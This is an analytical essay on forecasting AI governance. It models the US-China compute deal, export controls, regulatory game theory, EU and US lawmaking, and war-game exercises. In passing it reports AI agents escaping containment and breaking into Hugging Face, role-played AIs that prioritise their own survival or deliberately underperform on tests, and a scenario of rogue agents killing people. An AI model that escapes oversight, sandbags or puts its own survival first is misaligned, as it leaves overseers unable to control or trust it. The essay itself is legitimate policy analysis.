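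The scenario treats the two governments differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that America makes only good choices "by narrative fiat" while its rivals behave believably and thwart it when doing so serves them. American conduct is thus a fixed input, and China is a player whose consent the authors have to explain.

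Under the deal, both countries declare their AI chips, move them to data centres the other side can inspect, and publish their AI research. Each also gains the power to destroy any data centres the other builds after signing, which the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. New chips might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

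Kokotajlo gives three reasons for Americans to want the deal: AI systems might escape control, one company or president might gain dictatorial power, and frightened rivals might go to war. China has a further reason, because it is behind and publishing the research would let it catch up in algorithms, although the United States would keep more computing power. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and thinks the United States, as the leader, is probably less likely than China to want a deal.

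### Cheating on the deal

China could sign the deal and continue AI development in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. It also estimates that a project with a tenth of the computing power would go through the final acceleration to superintelligence about six times more slowly. If the same relationship held for smaller amounts, a project with a hundredth would be about 36 times slower. Astral Codex Ten says that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

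In the scenario, a covert project therefore has less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so China wouldn't find it worth trying. This doesn't follow from the low chance of success alone. A project with a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance of being caught is worth trying if winning is worth more than five times what China would lose by being caught. China's decision therefore depends on what its leaders stand to lose, as well as on how many chips they can hide.

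One reader objected that China would gain even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. This is a good reason for China to sign but not to cheat, since China would also get the slowdown by complying.

The threat of destruction is meant to deter cheating, but Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that neither side is likely to carry it out. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could start racing. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power by 2040 and China has 20%. After mutual destruction, both would fall back on stored chips, of which the United States has 80% and China 8%. China's computing power would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. Its leaders would accept that only if they were still convinced that a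 fast race was likely to end in disaster, and both countries' leaders may change their minds over ten years.

A failed deal could also leave the world worse off than no deal. Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, and Forethought calculates that a race to superintelligence that resumed in 2033 would run about 25 times faster than one in 2030. It suggests instead limiting the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly.

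### Could both sides accept it?

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared interest in avoiding disaster doesn't guarantee a deal both sides would accept. A deal that gave China access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but be hard for Washington to accept. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves.

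An invented example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose each government cares only about its share of world power, which is worth nothing after a catastrophe. American officials think that without a deal there is a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that if catastrophe is avoided they will end up with 80% of the power. Having no deal is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to them. A deal lowers the risk to 15%, Kokotajlo's rough figure for Plan A, so they would accept any share above 48/0.85, or about 56%. China's minimum share depends on what its leaders believe.

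| Risk of catastrophe, as China's leaders see it | Share they expect without a deal | Smallest share they would accept | Can both sides agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% without a deal, 15% with one | 20% | 14% | Yes |
| 40% without a deal, 15% with one | 50% | 35% | Yes |
| 5% either way | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 5% either way | 50% | 50% | No |

The two minimum shares add up to more than 100% only in the last row. Kokotajlo's view of China in July matches that row. He told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders would probably refuse a deal as long as they both dismissed loss of control and expected to prevail in the long run. He expects at least one of these beliefs to change, perhaps after more incidents like the July break-in by OpenAI's agents or once China's leaders see that they can't catch up.

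*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses less confidence that China will fall behind. It puts the American lead at about eight months and lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots. It also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a risky discovery, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. Governments would be reluctant to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes.

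A member of the Plan A team replied that the loose structure was deliberate and still better than no agreement. They conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more reason to want one. This helps only if American interest grows faster than Chinese interest fades. In the example, a more even race lowers the minimum the United States would accept and raises the minimum China would accept, so the obstacle is disagreement about who would win.

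Friedman reports the authors' own estimate that a signed deal would have a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. Combined with the 5–20% chance of adoption, that leaves a chance of about 3–10% that a deal is adopted and lasts a decade. The estimates are rough, but they show that Plan A's benefits depend far more on political choices than on inspection technology.

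Kokotajlo has since said that he would reorder events so that the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. One option is to make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25–50%. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese labs get many of their ideas by copying, spying, or training on the outputs of American models. A forecaster could represent this effect with a response rule, since China would slow down without its leaders choosing to.

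### Chip export controls

The American controls on AI chips are the best available test of how China responds to a policy. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. In October 2022 the controls barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them.

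A forecast that only subtracted the banned chips from China's expected purchases would have correctly predicted that China would have much less computing power than the United States, but it would have missed the chip smuggling.

China also made more of its own chips. Not all of this increase can be attributed to the controls, because Beijing had set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years earlier. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. But Huawei's output has stayed small next to Nvidia's, even on the Council on Foreign Relations' generous assumptions, so a forecast that held Chinese production fixed at a low level would have done fairly well on this point.

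A forecast that treated China as a fixed input would have done poorly at predicting what happened when the United States relaxed the rules. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The United States allowed Nvidia to sell the chip, but Beijing wanted companies to use domestic ones. Lifting a control therefore doesn't necessarily undo its effects, since China may no longer want to depend on the supplier.

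China also responded by restricting exports of other goods. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony. In October 2025 China greatly widened its controls on rare earths, ten days after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and both governments then suspended those measures for a year.

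Given the timing, China was probably reacting to American decisions, and the truce shows that it can respond to concessions as well as to pressure. However, the two countries were also fighting over tariffs in 2025, so a forecaster can't attribute that year's mineral controls to the dispute over chips alone. A forecast limited to computing power would have missed the controls' costs to American manufacturers and the bargaining power they gave China.

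On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal could be retaliation, a bargaining chip or an ordinary attempt to protect valuable technology. It suggests that Beijing thinks it has AI worth protecting, which a forecast that treated China only as a buyer and imitator would not have predicted.

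Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably also made cooperation less likely, emphasizing the role of smuggling. If Chinese officials don't know where the smuggled chips are, they can't prove that no secret project is using them, even if they sincerely want an agreement. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

If U.S. controls on China make a deal harder, how much that matters depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race anyway, so the United States loses little and gains from slowing its rival. In an assurance game, the same controls could prevent a joint pause that both governments would have preferred.

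## Regulators as players

Governments use export controls and treaties to influence foreign rivals, and they also regulate companies in their own territory. In the simplest forecasts, these regulations have a fixed date and strictness. A forecaster might assume, for example, that every medical chatbot sold in Europe will have to meet a certain safety standard from a certain day. Companies may still respond in ways the regulator did not intend. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises risk-based regulation for treating companies as largely passive, when they can move functions abroad, pass risks to customers or switch to similar practices that regulators watch less closely.

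A more sophisticated forecast treats the regulator as a first mover in a Stackelberg game. Suppose the regulator chooses a rule θ and companies reply with their best response, ω*(θ). The regulator then picks the θ that minimises

J(θ, ω*(θ))

where J measures the harm and cost the regulator cares about. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* describes this as "the best response to the best response". Companies can also move first, for instance by releasing a product that no rule covers yet.

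A forecaster can also treat the regulator as a player who reacts to companies, voters and other governments. The forecaster then has to predict how strict a rule will be, when it will take effect and whether anyone will enforce it.

### A rule that makes a product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for one industry. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. The developer then brings the model to safety level g, and the specialist raises it to a final level s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

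In the simplest version, revenue equals s and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. This happens when 2(s − g) = 1/2, so the specialist adds 0.25 however much the developer has added. The developer can predict this, and the same calculation leads it to add 0.25 too. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

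Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 but sets no requirement for the developer. The developer then does better by adding no safety, which leaves the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.240, just under its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The developer collects 0.245 at no cost, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. A forecaster who held the developer's behaviour fixed would have predicted no change, because the product already met the requirement.

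A requirement just above 0.375 would do more damage, cutting final safety by a quarter. A developer that adds nothing earns half the required level, which at that point is more than 0.1875. Requirements below 0.375 have no effect, and those above 0.5 raise safety as long as the firms still find the product worth making.

| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
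|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the specialist alone must meet a safety requirement of 1, a forecaster who assumes the developer's safety stays at 0.25 would expect the specialist to leave the market, because making up the difference would cost the specialist more than it would earn. In the model, the developer adds just enough safety to keep the specialist in. The specialist still makes no profit, so this forecast assumes that a firm will stay in the market when it neither gains nor loses by staying. If the requirement is above 2, neither firm can make the product without a loss.

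A rule on the developer alone never lowers safety, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. Rules on both firms work best in this example, doubling safety and raising both firms' profits. The firms could not achieve this by agreement, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.31 by adding its usual 0.25 and only 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it promised. The developer would foresee this and hold back too. A law that binds both firms solves this problem, which is one reason companies might ask for regulation.

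The backfiring effect also occurs beyond this numerical example. Laufer and colleagues analyze a version in which firms also choose how well the product performs. Assuming that costs rise with the square of investment, they prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires under a broad condition on costs. This condition ensures that both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, some rules were also harmful when the firms could bargain over how to split the revenue.

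Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law, so whether real laws backfire remains a separate question. The model assumes that regulators can measure safety and that companies obey. The main analysis also has just one specialist. A real developer sells the same AI model to many industries, so it would have less reason to neglect safety in response to a rule in one of them.

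The regulator in this model has no aims, because Laufer and colleagues set the minimum levels from outside the game. To turn the model into a Stackelberg game, a forecaster has to specify what the regulator wants. A regulator that cared only about safety and had no power over the developer should avoid requirements between 0.375 and 0.5, even though they look like cautious first steps.

### Announcing a rule and enforcing it

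A first mover gains from its position only if others believe it will do what it announced. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why others may not believe it. One of their examples concerns flood control. In a similar case from the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not bail out flood victims. After a flood, however, helping the victims is the better choice. People know this from past floods, so they don't believe the announcement.

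Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Let π be the policy a government will carry out later, x what companies do beforehand, and S the benefit to society. When the government makes its announcement, the effect of a slightly stricter policy is

dS/dπ = ∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ)

The last term is the benefit of changing what companies do in advance. By the time the government has to act, companies have already chosen x, so only ∂S/∂π remains. A government that then does what seems best will ignore the policy's effect on x, which is what made the policy worth announcing. The Lucas critique also concerns people who adjust to the policy they expect, but here the government is tempted to change the policy after they have adjusted.

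In an invented AI example, a regulator announces that it will block any model whose developer skipped safety testing.

| What happens | Value to the lab | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| The lab tests and launches | 7 | 5 |
| The lab skips testing and the regulator blocks the model | 0 | 0 |
| The lab skips testing and the regulator gives in | 10 | 2 |

If the lab skips testing, the public gets 2 if the regulator gives in and nothing if it enforces the rule. A lab that expects the regulator to give in will skip testing. A forecaster who took the announcement as a fixed input would predict 5 for the public, while the strategic forecast is 2.

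The lab would test if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 30%, because skipping would then earn it less than 7 on average. The regulator could create that expectation by giving up its discretion, perhaps through a law that makes the block automatic. It might also enforce the rule to protect its reputation, if giving in would reduce its payoff in future cases by more than 2. The forecaster therefore needs to know what the lab believes about the regulator, as well as what the law requires.

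In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study a related problem in which the company moves first. It can spend part of its resources looking for harms before launch, but this lowers the chance that its product will succeed. The regulator can investigate only after launch. It can then fine the company if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

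Figueroa and colleagues find that rules that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after launch remove the company's reason to investigate beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose dangers are unknown, so a company that finds a danger only gets fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products with unknown dangers, but fines for known dangers take all the profit, so the company still gains nothing by investigating. To encourage early investigation, lawmakers would have to accept some worse decisions later, for example by capping fines when the expected harm is large.

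This result applies best to products that companies can't easily modify after launch. AI developers can often update a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't recall one whose weights they have published.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

Some researchers model regulation without assuming that anyone works out a best response. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, describe large populations of users, developers and regulators. Users adopt AI or avoid it, developers follow safety rules or break them, and regulators enforce the rules or cut corners. In each population, strategies that pay well spread because others copy them. If y is the share of developers that comply, then

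dy/dt = y(1 − y) × (payoff from complying − payoff from breaking the rules).

Let x be the share of users who adopt AI and z the share of regulators that enforce the rules. If complying costs c and a caught violator loses u, compliance pays better when

uxz > c.

With c = 0.5, u = 1.5 and every user adopting AI, compliance spreads when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules.

In the basic model, enforcement always dies out because it costs money and regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules. Without enforcement, developers stop complying, however high the penalty u is. A forecaster who treated enforcement as a fixed input would wrongly expect a high enough penalty to make developers comply.

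Alalawi and colleagues then reward regulators for catching violators. In one example, enforcement costs 0.5 and each catch brings a net reward of 1.5. If every user adopts AI, enforcement benefits regulators only while more than a third of developers are breaking the rules. This can produce a cycle in which regulators crack down when violations are common, developers start to comply, regulators find few violators and relax, and violations return.

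Users can break the cycle if they adopt AI only when regulators have a good reputation, because a regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding. If funding is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, enforcement pays when more than an eighth of users do this, even if every developer complies. If enforcement costs 5, it doesn't pay even if all users do this. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) also finds that regulators tend towards inaction as costs rise, and that they are more inclined to act if inaction would damage their reputation. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), where users interact repeatedly with developers and can pay to monitor them, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run.

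These models contain no deliberate choice. A regulator that understood the cycle might keep enforcing to prevent the next wave of violations, but a population that copies success cannot plan ahead. Imitation is therefore closer to a response rule than to the behaviour of a player. Imitation also describes users better than developers or regulators, because there are only a few leading labs and the EU has a single AI Office.

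Alalawi and colleagues defend the approach because it does not require people to be fully rational or fully informed. Governments also do copy one another's laws, as the models' use of imitation assumes. The models are more useful for showing which incentives could sustain enforcement than for predicting when policy will change, because they measure time in rounds of imitation rather than months or years. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying labs, regulators and users with a mixture of such models, experiments and simulations.

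### Voters, industry and other governments

Elected officials care about votes, which gives well-organised groups influence over regulation. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn what rules AI requires, and an industry that grows more powerful while they learn. By the time policymakers know the best rule, the industry may be able to block it. The first companies in the market can also lobby for standards that suit their own technology and keep out competitors.

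Callander suggests giving authority to an independent agency before the industry is strong, although the industry might capture the agency later. By this argument, postponing a rule can change its content as well as its date. A forecasting model that only moved the same rule from 2026 to 2028 would leave out this possibility.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a sequence of choices within one country. The government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government tolerates evasion or steps up enforcement, and companies may finally leave the market. Regulators in different countries also respond to each other. Their governments compete for investment, and companies can play them off against each other.

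An invented example shows how one European law could have three effects. A company earns 30 in Europe, and following the law there would cost 10, plus either 5 to make a separate European version or 8 to use the European version everywhere. The company therefore makes a separate version, and customers elsewhere get no extra protection. If a separate version cost 12 instead of 5, the company would follow the European rules worldwide, which is known as the Brussels effect. If a separate version still cost 5 but the company earned only 12 in Europe, it would leave, because even the cheaper way of complying would cost 15.

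Lancieri and colleagues thought that both a Brussels effect for AI and worldwide agreement on rules were unlikely in the short to medium term. They expected countries to insist on their own rules where national interests were strongest and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They also argued that President Trump's January 2025 order, which withdrew several of the Biden administration's AI safety measures, could attract companies looking for looser rules and pressure stricter governments.

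Stricter governments can still influence foreign companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reported the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A forecaster who considered only American regulators would have missed one of the authorities that received the report.

### Europe's postponement

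The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2026 for duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for duties on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

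A fixed-input forecast based on the original law would have been wrong by 16 months for the first group of duties and 12 months for the second. A strategic forecast would have given more weight to delay. In July 2025, European business leaders publicly asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission ruled one out at the time, but the Commission proposed a delay that November. Competition with the United States gave it another reason to delay.

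The episode looks like time inconsistency. A firm deadline encourages companies to prepare, but if many are still unprepared when it arrives, enforcing it becomes less attractive. Companies that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare. Showing that this happened here would require evidence of what companies expected.

Much of the delay has a simpler explanation. European standards bodies were late writing the technical standards that companies would use to show they complied. A forecaster could have predicted a postponement by checking the standards bodies' progress, without modelling anyone's strategy. Lobbying and foreign competition may have affected how long the postponement was and how easily it passed.

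The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. It also kept the main duties for developers of general-purpose models, so the EU didn't simply give industry what it wanted. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule on the developer alone doesn't backfire, so their result gives no reason to expect the postponement itself to make developers less careful.

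### Lobbying over American bills

In the United States, companies face many regulators at once. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Developers therefore have a strong reason to want a single federal law that overrides the states. A forecaster who treated the text of a federal bill as fixed would miss developers' attempts to write it.

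An early attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a provision that would have barred them from doing so for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Parts of the industry had supported the provision, so a model in which the richest interest group wins would have predicted success. Republican governors and state officials had objected to losing their powers, and child-safety groups had also campaigned against it. A model with one government and one industry leaves out this kind of opposition, which is ordinary in American politics.

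On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would override some state laws.

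A fixed-input forecast would have estimated the main bill's chance of passing and the effects of its existing text, while a strategic forecast would have predicted that a leading developer would offer a version it preferred. Laufer and colleagues' model and Callander's argument both lead to this prediction, for different reasons. Anthropic might want a law that requires its competitors to do safety work it wants to do anyway, or it might want to prevent stricter rules. The draft is consistent with both motives, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

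After the criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Advocates who learned of the draft through a leak therefore influenced it within days. A model of private bargaining between Congress and a company would not have predicted this.

### Washington after the incidents

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. This contradicted the forecast, reasonable by early 2026, that the Trump administration was a fixed input that would leave AI developers alone. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, Fast Company Middle East reported. Some weeks later, Moonshot AI of China released a model called Kimi K3 and made its weights public.

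In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that U.S. export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Moonshot's release fits their argument, but the timing alone doesn't show that the company was responding to the American order, since it may have planned the release long before.

The main incidents came later, and by late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). A strategic forecast would have predicted that the administration would tighten its policy, because another incident would make inaction more embarrassing. Instead, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Associated Press reported.

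The change came soon afterwards, when Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September and announced an AI task force on 4 October. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

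The fixed-input forecast was right that the White House would resist strict, binding regulation, but it missed the access order, the Accord and the task force. The strategic forecast was right that officials would respond to danger, but wrong about when and how consistently they would do so. Electoral politics and company leaders' September calls for a slower pace probably explain the timing better than the incidents alone. With midterm elections on 3 November, Trump had reasons to reassure worried voters without alarming investors or supporters who dislike regulation.

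State governments acted independently of the federal government. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that weak safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. A forecast with a single American regulator would not have accounted for California suing three days before Trump's speech against regulation.

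## Role-play exercises and language-model players

To model a lab or a regulator as a player, a forecaster has to specify its goals and beliefs. In a role-play exercise, the organisers avoid this step by assigning people the roles of labs, governments and other parties and recording what they choose. Players can also take actions that no modeller thought to list, and the organisers can include an awkward extra party, such as a state government that sues a lab, by adding another player.

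### A game of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game has 8 to 12 people in four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all four can lose together. Each also has a budget and scores for soft, military and cyber power.

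Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among the available projects. The actions can be anything the players think of. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done that turn, and they can keep some choices secret.

The facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. If the Chinese government tries to steal Alphabet's research, for example, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and on the roll. If the teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them privately whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams put a lot of work into verification. If a team develops AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, the team can deploy it or hold it back. If the team deploys it, another roll usually helps decide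 whether the AI is safe.

After each game, the facilitator is supposed to fill in a form with an account of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. To write the paper, each facilitator listed the lessons they remembered, using the forms as a reminder, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them group the lists.

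### From choices to probabilities

If several groups play the same scenario, a forecaster can count how often each response occurs. Suppose ten groups play the example of labs A and B, and A announces a pause every time. B's team pauses in four games, carries on in five and speeds up in one. The probability of matching, m, is then 0.4 and the probability of speeding up, s, is 0.1. The formula −5 + 7(s − m) gives a change in risk of −7.1 percentage points.

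Even if the players behave exactly as real managers would, ten games give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to −4 points. The forecaster would need about 40 games to halve its width.

One game can still be useful as a scenario branch. If a B team responds by asking its government to set up a joint project with A, the forecaster can add that option to the model and estimate its probability in some other way.

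Different groups played the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, and nobody assigned a policy to some games and withheld it from others, so the games were not repeated trials of this kind. They can suggest how players tend to behave, but not how much a particular policy changes their behaviour.

### What the facilitators saw

When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it. Teams commonly stole AI models or research secrets from one another. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party then cheated.

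In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it. If about 40 teams had this choice and they were a random sample of real developers, the true rate of delay could still be as high as 7%.

The players were not a random sample, but they were probably more willing to delay than ordinary executives would be. In at least 25 of the games, most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. On the other hand, nobody would really die if the players deployed an unsafe system, and the game rewarded them for winning. The result is a reason to doubt that concern about safety is enough to make a leading developer stop, but it is weak evidence about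 how often a real developer would stop.

### The exercises behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's exercises cover a shorter and more dramatic period. More than a dozen of them, with hundreds of participants, informed AI 2027, so the players' choices probably influenced the reactions that AI 2027 includes as fixed inputs. The project has now run over 30 exercises in total. Each takes about four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

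In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a role-play game that opens just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Other people played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

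The other players may not know what the AI wants, and their guesses can matter more than its actual goals. In one exercise, somebody playing a well-intentioned AI kept announcing that the AI was deliberately underperforming on tests. This horrified the Western players, who assumed it was hostile. The AI's player explained afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition.

Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. These outcomes vary much more widely than the two endings of AI 2027, but the project reports no frequencies that a forecaster could turn into probabilities.

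The technology doesn't depend on the players in the same way. In Adler's game, AI abilities advanced at the pace forecast in AI 2027, which was faster than real progress in 2025. If real governments have more time than the players did, they might reach agreements the players could not.

### Changing one role

One person's account of two of these exercises suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on a single role. In one game, which resembled Plan A, the American president was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect a real president to be. The president led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's leaders were the competent and worried ones, they also considered American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

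The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, it was giving up a race it would probably have won, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed one, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading lab that weren't afraid of losing control of AI. It also couldn't win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. This fits the earlier bargaining example, in which a government that saw no extra danger in racing would accept no less than the share of power it expected to win.

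Still, two games are only anecdotal evidence. The leaders differed between them, but the players and the AI's aims may have differed too. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, although the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Another group of players might have reached a deal.

The organisers also chose how worried and competent each leader would be, so those traits are fixed inputs. A forecaster using the two games would have to estimate how likely a real president or Chinese leader is to resemble the one in the briefing.

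### Exercises with only one side

Participants in RAND's Day After AGI exercises play only one government. As *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. They discuss a crisis over two turns and recommend a response to the president. Notetakers record the questions central to the discussion, and the capabilities and plans that participants wished they had. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that its simulations number in the hundreds.

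In the Two Moonshots scenario, participants first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold for AGI and asks for direct government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs in another report titled *Infinite Potential*. Participants who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

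People given the same intelligence therefore disagreed in much the same way that the models of the United States and China differ. In those models, the size of the prize and the danger determine which game the two countries are playing. Recording participants' beliefs is useful because a forecaster who knows which advisers a president listens to could then use the exercises to estimate how the US government would react to a Chinese sprint.

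They reveal much less about Beijing. China is a fixed input in the exercise, because the script has it launch its programme and nobody plays the Chinese leaders who might call it off if the United States showed restraint.

Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In four runs, participants wanted to know above all who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan, but if AI agents had escaped human control, they would need China's help to contain them. They thought doing both would be very hard. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents were responsible. A model with separate games for a hostile China and a rogue AI would leave out this problem, because the government has to act before it knows which opponent it faces.

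Officials are often a minority in these exercises. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. A third report, RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a cyber crisis.

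### Hidden assumptions

People make the decisions in a role-play exercise, but the exercise still makes assumptions about behaviour because its rules determine what those decisions lead to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments were usually too slow. They also found that China could nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States. In the game, an American team that tries this may have to pass an extra check, which represents opposition in Congress or the courts. Both findings may be true of the real world, but the designers had already built them into the game.

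The facilitator's judgement of a single action can have a similar effect. Suppose a team that is falling behind values stopping the leader at 10, a failed attack at −8 and doing nothing at 0. It should attack if the chance of success is above 8/18, or about 44%. If the facilitator rules that the attack succeeds on a die roll of 4, 5 or 6, the chance is 50% and the team attacks. If the attack needs a 5 or a 6, the chance is 33% and the team holds back. The recorded decision would differ even though the players' aims were the same.

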